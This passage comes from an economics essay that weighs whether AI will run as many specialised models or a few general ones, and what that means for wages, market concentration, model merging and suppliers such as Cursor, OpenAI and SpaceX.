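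AI could make contracts cheaper to write and monitor, which would favour buying, but it could also make large organisations easier to manage, which would favour making. Hanson doesn't work out which effect would be larger. He relies on history, in which some kinds of system have become more integrated and others less so, with no overall trend towards integration. That is a sensible starting point, and it puts the burden of proof on people who think AI will be different. They can point out that, since 2019, firms have learned to spread the cost of one very expensive base model over hundreds of different jobs. Hanson accepts that efficiencies of this kind can make firms large, but this one applies to firms that train base models and not necessarily to those that adapt them.

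Hanson doesn't claim that small firms will win automatically. He lists things that already encourage large technology firms: incentives to pool patents, the fixed cost of complying with regulation, taxes and rules that apply to exchanges between firms but not within them, and a lack of "common carrier" arrangements, under which the owner of a network must serve anyone who wants to use it. He says anyone worried about very large AI firms should start with these. For example, a common-carrier rule might require the owner of a base model to serve every seller of medical models on the same terms as its own medical division.

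### Niches, and Patel's objection

Sutskever expects firms to divide the market even if they all have AI that can learn anything. He thinks of superintelligence as something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old, who knows little but learns very fast. One copy becomes a programmer and another a doctor. He told Patel that AI able to learn as well as a person might be 5 to 20 years away. Patel asked why the company that built it first wouldn't keep all the gains.

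Sutskever first answered that rivals catch up. When one company has made an advance, others have produced something similar after a while, and the competition has pushed prices down. He expects this to continue. Even if rivals can't tell how the new system works, they will know that a different approach is possible and will start looking for it.

Sutskever then told Patel that companies would specialize because "competition loves specialization," in markets as in evolution. One company might be much better in some complicated area of the economy, another in a different area, and a third at litigation. Patel pointed out that a general learner could learn another company's field. Sutskever agreed, but said that the company already there would have used a great deal of computing and experience to become excellent, and a newcomer would not want to start from the beginning.

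As an invented example, suppose it costs $50 million to learn litigation and $1 to answer each request, and customers make 10 million requests a year. The first company charges $11, so it earns $100 million a year above its running costs. If a rival expects the price to fall to $1 once there are two sellers, it will never recover its $50 million, so it looks for a field with no seller instead. The first company keeps the niche to itself, and customers go on paying $11. If the rival expects the price to settle at $3, with each company serving half the customers, it will earn $10 million a year and recover the cost in five years. It may well enter, in which case the price falls and the first company no longer has the niche to itself.

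The two parts of Sutskever's answer conflict within any one field, because prices fall where companies sell much the same thing but hold up where the cost of learning keeps rivals away. His remarks about the nearer future fit this. He said that if present methods stall, AI companies could have enormous revenue but perhaps no profits, because they would struggle to make their products different.

Patel also objected that companies would settle in different niches only if many of them got the new kind of AI at about the same time. If one company got it well before the others, that company could put a copy into every job in the economy and have each copy learn that job. He added that one model could merge what all its copies had learned. Sutskever called the objection "a valid argument", but said his "strong intuition" was that things would not go that way, and that practice differs from theory.

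How much the objection matters depends on the cost of learning a job and the length of the leader's head start. At $50 million per field, learning a thousand fields costs $50 billion. Patel mentioned public estimates that companies like OpenAI were spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments. At that rate, learning all thousand fields would take about nine years, enough time for others to establish themselves. At $5 million per field, the total is $5 billion, and the leader could cover everything within a year. Sutskever's prediction of niches therefore depends on learning being expensive, although his comparison of AI to a brilliant fifteen-year-old suggests that it will be cheap.

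Sutskever's intuition could still be right. A company that wants its AI to become a good litigator may need real clients and real cases, and more computing power won't make courts move faster. He hinted at this when he mentioned experience alongside computing, but he didn't develop it into a reply. Patel has the better argument for now, since Sutskever has offered only an experienced person's guess.

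### Gradual change, falling prices, shared profits

Together, these arguments suggest an economy in which AI takes over work gradually, prices fall and many firms share the profits, though no single writer supports all of this.

Gradual change could be good for workers. In the earlier worked example, the wage rose until AI could do about 70% of all tasks, and then fell. If specialised models arrive for a few occupations at a time, workers get some years of higher wages before the fall. They would miss those years if a general model raised the share of tasks AI could do from 50% to 90% in one step.

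But small steps can follow one another quickly. Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* predicts that coordinated specialists will shorten the path to AI that transforms the economy. Developers could update one specialised model in days without retraining the whole system, whereas development cycles in 2025 took months. If he is right, many specialists would bring faster change, though perhaps still without a single sudden jump.

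The prediction that prices will fall rests on competition between similar companies, as Sutskever describes, and on small models costing less to run. Customers benefit from those savings only if competition forces sellers to pass them on.

In his 2025 essay, Drexler expects organisations with expert knowledge but little money to contribute their own models. He was more cautious in his 2019 report, where he wrote that automating AI research was compatible with both wide distribution and strong centralisation, and that fast progress with proprietary tools could open large gaps between the leader and everyone else. He also described a large advantage for centralised learning within a single field. For example, a company whose self-driving cars cover millions of miles a day can learn from far more driving than a newcomer with fifty cars. So there might be hundreds of different services but only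 one or two serious suppliers of each.

### Choosing narrow AI deliberately

Some people want a world of narrower AI whether or not the market would produce it. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes to close the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose, and to build powerful, trustworthy tools instead. He objects to the combination of these three properties, and counts systems that are autonomous but not general among the least problematic. Making a system narrow is therefore one way for it to be permitted under his proposal.

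In the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* on what to build, Aguirre claims that such tools could provide almost everything humanity wants from AI, and that people could probably keep them under control. Limits would need international cooperation, but Aguirre thinks they would leave room for an enormous AI industry, and that humanity could still decide to go further later, with strong safety guarantees. Sutskever offered a milder version of this idea when he told Patel that superintelligent AI could be both narrow and useful, and that there could be many such systems.

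A proposal like Aguirre's makes most sense if the other arguments for specialists are partly wrong. If specialists outperform general models, as Goldfeder and colleagues believe, we lose very little by banning general models, and few people will want to break the ban. If general models are better, banning them means losing real benefits, and every company and country has a reason to break the ban.

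If the ban left a tenth of all tasks to people, the earlier worked example suggests that it would hardly reduce output while AI capacity was scarce. Once capacity was plentiful, the ban would cut output by almost half but keep wages far higher than they would be without it. "Almost everything humanity wants" might then fairly describe what most workers would care about, but not total output.

Aguirre acknowledges that concentration is a separate problem. A rule against general AI would not stop one company from owning all the best tools. Strict licensing could make that more likely, because it brings fixed compliance costs, which Hanson lists among the things that favour large firms.

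Drexler's work contains two objections to plans of this kind, although he didn't direct them at Aguirre. In 2019 he wrote that comprehensive services would make AGI easier to build, and that because so many people want to build it, somebody probably will unless others prevent it. By 2025 he thought that restrictions on computing would lose their effectiveness as developers learned to combine cheap specialists. An orchestrator could direct enormous resources while having few capabilities of its own. By his calculation, each 50-billion-parameter model takes only 1% of the computing needed for the large general model. A cap on the computing used in any single training run could therefore forbid the general model but allow all hundred specialists and the orchestrator that coordinates them.

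## The case that one general model displaces the specialists

The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, two early critics of Drexler's 2019 report, expected that a world of many specialised models would not last. They accepted that collections of services would probably arrive before any single system that could do everything, but they thought unified systems would eventually outperform the collections.

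### Systems trained as a whole

Engineers can build a self-driving car from separate parts that spot pedestrians, predict their movements and steer the car, deciding in advance what information passes between the parts. Or they can use end-to-end training, where they train one network to turn camera images directly into steering, adjusting all of it after every mistake. In his summary of Drexler's report, Shah concluded from deep learning that end-to-end training works better wherever it is possible. He wrote that it already worked better in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be pulling ahead in robotics. He expected assembled systems to appear first, because they need less computing, and end-to-end systems to overtake them later.

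Ngo also mentioned end-to-end training in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), and he made two further arguments. One is that many tasks don't divide cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep a changing overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. The other is that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so if many services need similar faculties, it is probably more efficient to unify them. Ngo thought it would be more efficient still if the unified system could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to keep retraining it.

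Drexler disagreed that unified agents are more efficient. In emails that Shah published, he attributed that intuition to "an illusion of simplicity" created by hiding a complicated mechanism inside a closed box. His report also claims that most complex tasks consist of subtasks that interact very little. Ngo's example of writing an essay about someone else's theory shows that the subtasks of some tasks interact more, but it doesn't show how much paid work is like that.

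Even if end-to-end training always works better, the result could be many specialised models, each trained end to end, rather than one general model. Shah was comparing two ways of doing a given task, and after his exchange with Drexler he wrote that it was reasonable to expect the integrated systems to stay specialised for particular tasks.

Ngo's argument about shared faculties comes closer to supporting a single model. But developers have since found a partial substitute by putting the shared faculties in a base model and specialising it afterwards. One commenter on Shah's post described something close to this, a language model that serves text classifiers, keyboard correction and translation, and learns from the errors of all three. To make specialised models unnecessary, developers would need the last thing Ngo mentioned, a system that learns new jobs so quickly that nobody bothers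 to prepare a model for each.

### Why people specialise

*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* gives a more general reason to expect one model. It responds to Seb Krier, who wrote that a single genius model would not do all the work, because inference costs money and a model's context window (the amount of text it can consider at once) is finite. Krier added that most innovations come from cooperation and competition.

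The essay argues that people cooperate because of their limits. Nobody can hold all knowledge, live long enough to learn everything, or copy a skill from a colleague's brain. Prices and contracts help people work around these limits. However, an AI that had mastered contract law could copy the relevant weights to another AI. The author asks why such AIs would "remain separate enough to need trade".

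One good argument that a general model would displace the specialists is based on the cost of training experts. Every new surgeon spends years learning what other surgeons already know, whereas a second copy of an AI surgeon costs only the computing needed to run it, so one of the main reasons for having separate occupations would disappear.

Computing power would still be scarce, however. A chip working on contract law can't work on medicine at the same time, so someone would still have to decide how many copies do each job, and even a sole owner might use internal prices to decide. The essay also appeals to idealised mathematical models in which one intelligence can absorb others and do any task almost as well as each of them. Those models ignore the cost of computing, which was part of Krier's objection.

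Patel had described something similar in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines a "mega-Sundar", named after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, that sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn. He expects the copies to differ in complex skills, which take many parameters to store, but to share most facts, which take few. Specialised models would still exist in his firm, but the central model would keep replacing them. Patel was only 25% sure that the essay was roughly right.

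Patel's objection to Sutskever rests on the same idea. He argued that if copies of one model learned every job and merged what they had learned, the combined model would be superintelligent for practical purposes, even if no AI had rewritten its own software. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a version suggested by Beren Millidge, in which the working agents have a core of general ability plus the knowledge their jobs require, and a "hive mind" model periodically trains on what they learn.

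### Can the copies be put back together?

Several people who replied to the left-brain essay doubted that pooling would be so easy. A model can learn a job without changing its weights by keeping its experience in its context window, and its owner can copy that text into another model's window. One problem is that the receiving window eventually fills up.

This quickly becomes expensive. Patel writes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. A million tokens would therefore take 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes its weights occupy, and a thousand jobs of that length would take 320 terabytes. Newer methods can compress this data, but the total still grows with every job.

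The essay's author answered that copies could exchange summaries. The author argued that most people become competent at a job within six months to three years, and that an AI would already know much of what they learn because it is common to the profession. The rest, on this view, is mainly who the clients and colleagues are and what they want. That may be true of many jobs, but another commenter pointed out that a skill recorded in one copy's notes may depend on other things that copy has learned, and might not work once someone extracts it.

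The alternative is to put the experience into the weights, which researchers usually call continual learning. Patel argues that one job provides too little data for this. Cursor, a programming tool, has a model that learns which suggested edits programmers accept, but it learns this same thing from every user and has more than 400 million requests a day to learn from. Patel had not yet seen models that learned different things for different users in this way.

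Patel thinks one promising method is on-policy self-distillation. After a long working session, the developer trains the model to make the same predictions without the session's history as it made with that history. He forecasts that by the end of 2027 a model could work beside someone for a week and, if the person approved of the work, pass the lessons to the base model.

#### Merging separately trained models

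A commenter also warned that copies which update their weights separately might no longer be compatible. The simplest way to merge models shows why. Let *w* be the weights of the base model, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the changes that training in law and in medicine made to them. The merged model has weights

*w* + *a*(*d*₁ + *d*₂),

where *a* sets how strongly to apply the changes. If legal training raised one weight by 0.3 and medical training lowered it by 0.3, the changes cancel and the merged model gets neither. If the two kinds of training mostly changed different weights, both skills can survive.

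Experiments in 2026 found that merging models into one sometimes made results worse and sometimes did not. *SimMerge* (2026) found that, with several fixed merging formulas, results became much worse when a third model was added to the first two, then partly recovered with a fourth. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) got better results by adapting five specialists before merging them, so that their changes conflicted less. It scored the merged model on each specialist's own subject as a percentage of that specialist's score. The best merged models averaged 102.9% and 104.6%, although an average can hide a loss in one subject if another improves.

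*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines specialists in mathematics and code without further training, and the combined model keeps most of what each had gained. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The number of specialists combined in such work is also small. *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026) tests how well merging works as that number grows, but only up to five.

Developers of larger models more often use distillation, in which one model learns from others. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each, in areas that include mathematics, coding, search and safety. The developers trained them separately, then used them all to teach a single student model. The student attempts a task, the relevant specialist predicts each token of the attempt, and training moves the student's predictions towards the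 specialist's. The report cites similar earlier recipes from DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi, so large companies use the method too.

The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives two reasons for training twelve models to produce one. Training on every subject at once can pull the weights in competing directions, and training on one subject after another can make the result depend on the order. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with an image model trained on mixed tasks, which did well overall but fell short of the best achievable results in some areas. Its developers therefore distilled specialists into it.

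Goldfeder and colleagues were right that tasks can interfere with one another during training, but developers have responded by training specialists and then combining them. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) points out that one merged model usually costs less to deploy than several specialists with comparable abilities, so developers also have a commercial reason to combine them. A specialised model can therefore be a step in making a general one, and customers may never see it.

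The specialists in these experiments started out very similar. The five in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) all came from the same base model, and their shared architecture and vocabulary made it possible to merge them. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) likewise starts every specialist from the model that will later absorb it. Merging therefore looks feasible for a modest number of recently separated copies. These experiments don't test copies that have spent years in different jobs, which might have drifted much further apart.

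Competing companies' models would be even harder to combine because they are built on different base models. One company could train its model on a rival's answers, but the Solar Open 2 report explains that copying finished answers is a poor substitute because the model being trained gets no guidance on what to do after its own mistakes.

#### Forgetting

New learning can also overwrite old learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that the problem gets worse as language models get larger, and other evidence that fine-tuning only a small set of added weights reduces it. *TFGN* (2026) reports almost no forgetting in a model with 8 billion parameters after three rounds of further training, each on a billion tokens. That is encouraging, but a pooled learner would need to learn thousands of jobs.

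Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" the left-brain essay relies on, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has an incentive to be optimistic in public, since he co-founded a laboratory to build agents that learn continuously. In the same interview he argues that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations always need updating. If he is right, no model will ever finish learning every job, though a single model could still keep learning.

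#### Private information

The objection about private information is different, because better algorithms wouldn't remove it. A commenter on the essay observed that an AI working for a company needs internal documents that other copies don't have, and that this might bring back a world of many agents. Patel thinks what an AI must learn about a particular organisation "simply can't be stuffed into a shared training run". He is concerned with how varied the information is, but confidentiality matters too. Two law firms on opposite sides of a case wouldn't want one model to merge what it had learned from both. The better the model learned, the more they would have to lose, so they would probably pay for separate copies.

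Being able to merge AIs doesn't mean they will all become one model. One commenter expected a single model that could learn any job quickly, but not one that had the skills for every job at once. That version seems more plausible. Each customer would have a copy with its own memory, and the copies would share whatever their owners allowed.

### Faster growth, fewer sellers

With either kind of general model, occupations would no longer have to wait for someone to develop a specialist for each of them. This would matter most for occupations that employ too few people to repay the cost of a specialised model. In the earlier worked example, automating the last tenth of tasks when AI capacity is plentiful nearly doubles output but makes wages collapse. The position therefore implies faster growth, and an abrupt fall in wages if the last tasks are automated quickly.

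*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes a stronger claim by Patel, that pooled experience might produce an intelligence explosion "even if there's no more algorithmic progress". Sutskever was less sure how fast growth would be, because the world is big and its parts move at different speeds. Research might benefit in particular. A speaker on an Epoch AI podcast observed that large projects are hard to divide among people who only faintly understand how their part fits into the whole. Larger, fully integrated minds would reduce that difficulty.

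By December 2025, Patel expected diminishing returns. He wrote that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot and the next thousand would learn less. He suspected that the gains would follow a power law in the number of copies at work.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model makes mistakes on 20% of jobs when only one copy is learning, and that the rate falls in proportion to *N*^−0.3 as *N* copies pool their experience. A leader with 1,000 copies then makes mistakes on about 2.5% of jobs, and a rival with 100 copies on about 5%. When the leader has a million copies and the rival 100,000, the rates are about 0.3% and 0.6%. The rival makes about twice as many mistakes in both cases, but the difference in rates shrinks from 2.5 percentage points to 0.3. Customers might ignore the smaller difference in routine consulting, though perhaps not in surgery.

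This is one reason Patel does not expect the first company with continual learning to dominate the market. He also expects the ability to arrive in stages, with rivals copying each stage soon after it appears and human-level learning taking perhaps another 5 to 10 years. He thinks a company that suddenly had the complete version would win. His prediction about concentration therefore depends more on how suddenly the ability arrives than on whether copies can merge.

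The left-brain essay's evidence also suggests that general models would have several owners. It describes OpenAI, DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as all having models near the top at almost every task, and says that each company quickly adopts the others' innovations. If this continued, general models could displace most specialised ones and customers would still have four suppliers. The market for specialised models would become much more concentrated, as thirty sellers of medical models might lose their business, but ownership of base models would not necessarily become more concentrated.

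In his essay on automated firms, Patel expects companies to grow, because AI copies that understand one another perfectly would make work much cheaper to organise internally. But he doesn't think one giant firm is inevitable, because a firm that plans everything itself still needs market profits and losses to tell whether its plans are good.

He also thinks private data would protect some specialists, much as driving data protects the company with the larger fleet in Drexler's example. A rival carmaker could create an AI engineer as skilled as any at Tesla, but it still wouldn't have Tesla's data. A specialised company with data like that could survive losing its specialised model, provided it didn't give the data to the general model's supplier.

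## The case that many models can leave the same few firms in control

Even a specialised company with valuable data may depend on whoever supplied its base model. Barnett put this dependence at the centre of his 2023 revision of Drexler's forecast. He still expected many specialised services, but thought most of the important ones would be modified versions of a few base models, which only a few firms could afford to train.

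Drexler had not ruled out such concentration. A commenter on Barnett's post recalled him saying that he could easily imagine the whole collection of services being housed on one floor of DeepMind's building. Barnett agreed that Drexler's report allowed for concentrated development, but thought base models made it "nearly certain".

### Sharing the cost of automation

Barnett took Drexler's report to describe a world in which developers train a separate model for every task, from scratch and with as little computing as the task allows. AI would then take over tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least computing. Barnett thought this approach made sense with the tiny training budgets of 2018 but becomes very wasteful once adequate performance takes a training run of 10²⁵ calculations, because each model has to relearn much of what the others have learned.

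He illustrated the saving with invented figures. Suppose automating any one task costs $1 trillion. If developers start from scratch each time, the second and third tasks each cost another $1 trillion. But if $999 billion of the first $1 trillion pays for a base model, the second task costs only the $1 billion needed to adapt that model.

In an economy with 100 tasks and $1 trillion a year to spend on automating them, building a hundred models from scratch costs $100 trillion and takes 100 years. With a shared base, the models cost $999 billion plus 100 × $1 billion, or $1.099 trillion, and developers finish early in the second year. AI takes over the first task on the same day in both cases, but the other 99 tasks take another 99 years if developers build each model from scratch and about five weeks if the models share a base.

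Both worlds end up with a hundred specialised models, but they differ in how much of the cost the models share. This affects who can supply the models as well as how fast they arrive. In the from-scratch world, a firm that has automated translation has no advantage in automating driving, because it needs another $1 trillion like everyone else. In the shared-base world, the base model's owner can add driving for $1 billion, while a newcomer without access to a base needs the full $1 trillion. If the owner sells access, a firm with $1 billion can enter too, so there can be many more suppliers than in the from-scratch world, but the owner sets the terms of access.

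Barnett concluded that automation would come in one big lump, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted. But he acknowledged that generality grew gradually from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he guessed that AI would need between 100,000 and 10 billion times more computing for training to go from automating a few valuable tasks to automating almost everything. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, estimated that the computing used for leading models had grown 4.1 times a year over the previous 15 years. At that rate, the increase Barnett guessed would take between 8 and 16 years. The five weeks in the example come from assuming that the base is useless until it is complete.

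The example also depends on cheap adaptation. The next table keeps the cost of the first task at $1 trillion and varies the share spent on the base.

| Share that pays for the base | Base model | Each adaptation | A hundred models | Time at $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | $999 billion | $1 billion | $1.1 trillion | 1.1 years |
| 90% | $900 billion | $100 billion | $10.9 trillion | 11 years |
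| 50% | $500 billion | $500 billion | $50.5 trillion | 51 years |
| 25% | $250 billion | $750 billion | $75.3 trillion | 75 years |
| 0% | none | $1 trillion | $100 trillion | 100 years |

Composer 2, a coding model that the programming tool Cursor released in March 2026, is a real case near the bottom of the table. After users noticed references to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi as the base. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model. Cursor used the same base for Composer 2.5 in May, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own training at 85% of the computing. If every task were like this, a shared base would save only 15 to 25% of the cost,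 and most of Barnett's lump would disappear.

The company reported these figures itself, and they measure computing rather than money. Cursor was also trying to match the best coding models in the world. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking at 63.9. A model that drafts ordinary leases could probably be trained with much less computing. Still, Barnett's argument depends on adaptation being cheap for most tasks, and it wasn't cheap in coding, the specialised market where companies have competed hardest.

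### Why anyone would specialise

Barnett argued that even if one base model could do almost any job, there would still be specialised models, because a general model is expensive to run. After fine-tuning it for a job, a developer would compress it as far as acceptable performance allowed. He expected a translation model to need far less computing than a model that does a chief executive's work. The latter model might need to be extremely general, in which case nobody would narrow it just to save on running costs.

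Suppose, with invented figures, that a general model costs 1 cent per request, a specialised one costs 0.1 cents, and the adaptation costs $2 million. Each request saves 0.9 cents, so the adaptation pays for itself after about 220 million requests. A translation service would soon handle that many, but a tool for a rare kind of lawsuit might never do so, and its users would stay with the general model. If Barnett's reasoning is right, we should therefore expect specialised models for common work and a general model for the rest.

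A shift to specialised models doesn't determine who will own them. An independent company made Composer 2.5, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes as rivalling GPT-5.5 at coding for a lower price. But the owner of a base model has the same reason to make cheap versions for common jobs, and can see from its own traffic which jobs are common.

The inference argument also weakens Barnett's claim that a firm whose training run is a hundred times smaller than the leader's will have effectively no customers. If a small, compressed model is good enough for translation, a firm far behind the leader may be able to supply one too. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* likewise predicted very few suppliers only for the most advanced models, and intense competition among less advanced ones. The leader might still make better small models by using its large one to train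 them. Barnett's case for concentration is strongest for work that needs the most capable models.

### How many base models the market can pay for

Korinek and Vipra set out the economics behind Barnett's argument. They start from the same three costs as the earlier algebra, for pre-training (*F*), adaptation (*A*) and inference (*c*), and from the economies of scale and scope that follow. They then ask how many developers the market can support, since each must recover its own *F* from what customers pay above running costs.

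Suppose customers pay $10 billion a year above running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $1 billion a year. The market can support ten developers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models has grown about 3.1 times a year. After three years at that rate, staying at the frontier would cost each developer about $30 billion a year. If the $10 billion from customers doubles every year, it reaches $80 billion, enough for two developers. If it triples every year, it reaches $270 billion, enough for nine. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether investment needs or expected profits will rise faster, so their argument establishes a pressure towards concentration but not when concentration would happen.

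Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies competed at a loss for years until one or a few survivors dominated each market. The survivors benefited from economies of scale and scope, network effects, data from users, and users' reluctance to switch. Network effects, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, are much weaker for AI models, because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. User data help improve the models, but they are not the main source of improvement. They also cite work by Gans showing that a lagging firm can benefit more than the leader from additional data, if the returns to data diminish quickly enough. AI therefore resembles the earlier platforms more in its economies of scale and scope than in the advantages of having more users.

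The obvious objection is that the leading developers are close rivals. In September 2024, on a popular ranking in which users judge competing answers, the top model had about a 52% chance of beating the second and a 57% chance of beating the fifth. The original GPT-4 was 130 points behind the leader, and the ranking's formula gives it a chance of

1/(1 + 10^(130/400)) ≈ 32%.

So an 18-month-old model would still have won almost a third of the comparisons. Elon Musk's company xAI took third place within 17 months of its founding, which shows that a newcomer with enough money could catch up.

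Korinek and Vipra doubt that competition can stay this fierce, though they accept that there would be little reason to worry if it did. When rivals sell nearly identical products, each gains by undercutting the others until the price barely covers running costs, which economists call Bertrand competition. Customers benefit, but nobody recovers the cost of training at that price. Some developers must then leave the market, find a way to make their models different, or rely on a parent company with other income. Price competition is good evidence that no single firm is in control today, but it can also reduce the number of firms.

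### When the base model is free to download

An open-weight base model would weaken Barnett's conclusion more than price competition would. If someone published the $999 billion base model in his example, any firm with $1 billion and enough computers could offer a model for one of the tasks without the publisher's consent. The hundred models would then have different owners, even though they shared nearly all their costs.

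Many families of this kind already exist. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examines 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish them, and traces which models descend from which. One family consists of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and 146 models that IBM and outside developers made from it. This fits Barnett's prediction about common ancestors. But Granite's weights are public, so IBM doesn't necessarily control the models descended from it.

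The number of descendants a model has is also a poor measure of specialisation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it was made by further training, merging or quantizing another model. Quantizing stores the weights less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run, but the copy does the same jobs as its parent. Some of the models on Hugging Face are therefore cheaper versions of a general model rather than specialists.

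It is less clear who will keep paying for open models. Korinek and Vipra give two reasons why Meta published its Llama models. Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving a model away didn't reduce its main income, and its first model was too far behind the leaders to attract attention in any other way. The licence excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users, to keep rival social networks from benefiting. A company with these motives can stop publishing when it catches up or when its business changes. Sellers of specialised models would keep the weights they already had, but those would fall behind as the leading models improved. Korinek and Vipra add that serious safety risks could end the open release of highly capable models.

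### Computing capacity

Even if every base model were free, the few companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity could have a great deal of influence over specialised firms.

Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that this kind of concentration follows from the way companies improve AI and is not a temporary market failure. They improve their models mainly by using more computing power and data. Companies with large data centres learn more from each generation of models, earn more from it and invest the proceeds in the next. He criticises economists' task-based models for treating technology as something that arrives from outside and changes the cost of each task. Those models can't explain why developers pursue the methods that favour the largest investors.

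His argument depends on large-scale computing remaining the best route to improvement. The move from pre-training towards later stages of training does not obviously change that, since Cursor's own training used three to six times as much computing as training its base model did. Expensive adaptation reduces concentration by making the owner of the base model less important, because the base accounts for less of the cost, but increases it by making the owner of the computers more important.

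Cursor's later history illustrates the second effect, because it had customers and a competitive specialised model of its own but was still bought by a company that owned computing capacity. A month after releasing Composer 2, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI and its Colossus data centre. The agreement gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee. SpaceX used the option in June and completed the purchase in August. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* describes access to SpaceX's computing as a central reason for the deal.

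Owners of computing capacity also compete for customers, which limits their power. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, although the two companies sell rival models (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). High chip prices also attract investment. Korinek and Vipra list public programmes of more than $50 billion in the United States, €43 billion in the European Union and a Chinese fund of $47.5 billion. New factories take years to build, so scarcity could give the present owners considerable but temporary power.

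### Who chooses the model

Most customers use AI through a product whose owner decides which models to use, and they never deal with the company that trained a base model. An orchestrator would choose between models thousands of times a day, so customers might not notice if it favoured its owner's models.

Base-model companies have been moving into this position. By 2024, Google and Microsoft had put their AI into office software, and outside developers had made more than a hundred thousand customised versions of ChatGPT. Korinek and Vipra call these versions a possible first step towards a platform. A base-model company can also favour particular customers. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which gave them a head start over their competitors.

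The product's owner can instead become strong enough to resist its suppliers. Cursor bought models from OpenAI and Anthropic while competing with both. The Decoder points out that both suppliers offered cheap flat-rate plans of their own, which left Cursor little freedom over its prices and made building its own model a strategic necessity.

Two weeks after Cursor's sale to SpaceX, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and would not supply future ones (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 28 August 2026). The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said that Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms.

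Cursor did not seem very vulnerable. Its chief executive said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its users' traffic, and Anthropic promised more computing capacity for its own models in Cursor. Users could also connect their own OpenAI accounts or reach the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and in early December it signed a new agreement that included its GPT-6 models, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). (SpaceX had by then renamed Cursor "Grok Build".) Easy switching clearly made the threat less serious, but it may not be why OpenAI changed its mind, since the company has not explained its decision.

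This is the best evidence so far that a specialised product need not depend on one supplier. But how far switching spreads power depends on how many independent suppliers there are. When the tool changed its name in November, Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) listed models from Anthropic and Google and some open-weight systems among the tool's options. A company can tolerate losing one of a few suppliers, but a price rise by all of them would be much harder to escape. Smaller companies also have less bargaining power. AI Central's *Access Revoked* recounts that Anthropic restricted access for another coding tool, Windsurf, in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it.

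Switching also costs more for a firm that has adapted a base model than for one that only sends requests to it. The latter can send its next request to a different general model within seconds. A firm that has fine-tuned one company's base can reuse its training data and tests on another base, but it must pay for the adaptation again. In Barnett's example, that costs $1 billion, a thousandth of the first task's cost. With Composer 2's proportions, it would cost three-quarters as much as starting from nothing. A firm may therefore become more tied to one base as it spends more on specialising.

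### Common owners and competition law

Companies that look independent may have the same investors. Korinek and Vipra report that by 2024 Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, Inflection and Mistral; Alphabet and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic; and Nvidia had invested in Inflection and Cohere. Economists call it common ownership when one investor holds stakes in competing firms, and they worry that it gives those firms less reason to compete.

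Suppose a price cut would raise one developer's profit by $8 million and lower its rival's by $10 million. An investor who owns 10% of both companies would gain $0.8 million and lose $1 million, and so would oppose the cut, while the first developer's other shareholders would want it. This matters only if the investor can influence the decision, and a 10% shareholder often can't. The contracts that accompany these investments may matter more. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models, and they warned that it could use this position to strangle OpenAI. At least part of that exclusivity had ended by August 2026, when customers could also reach OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud.

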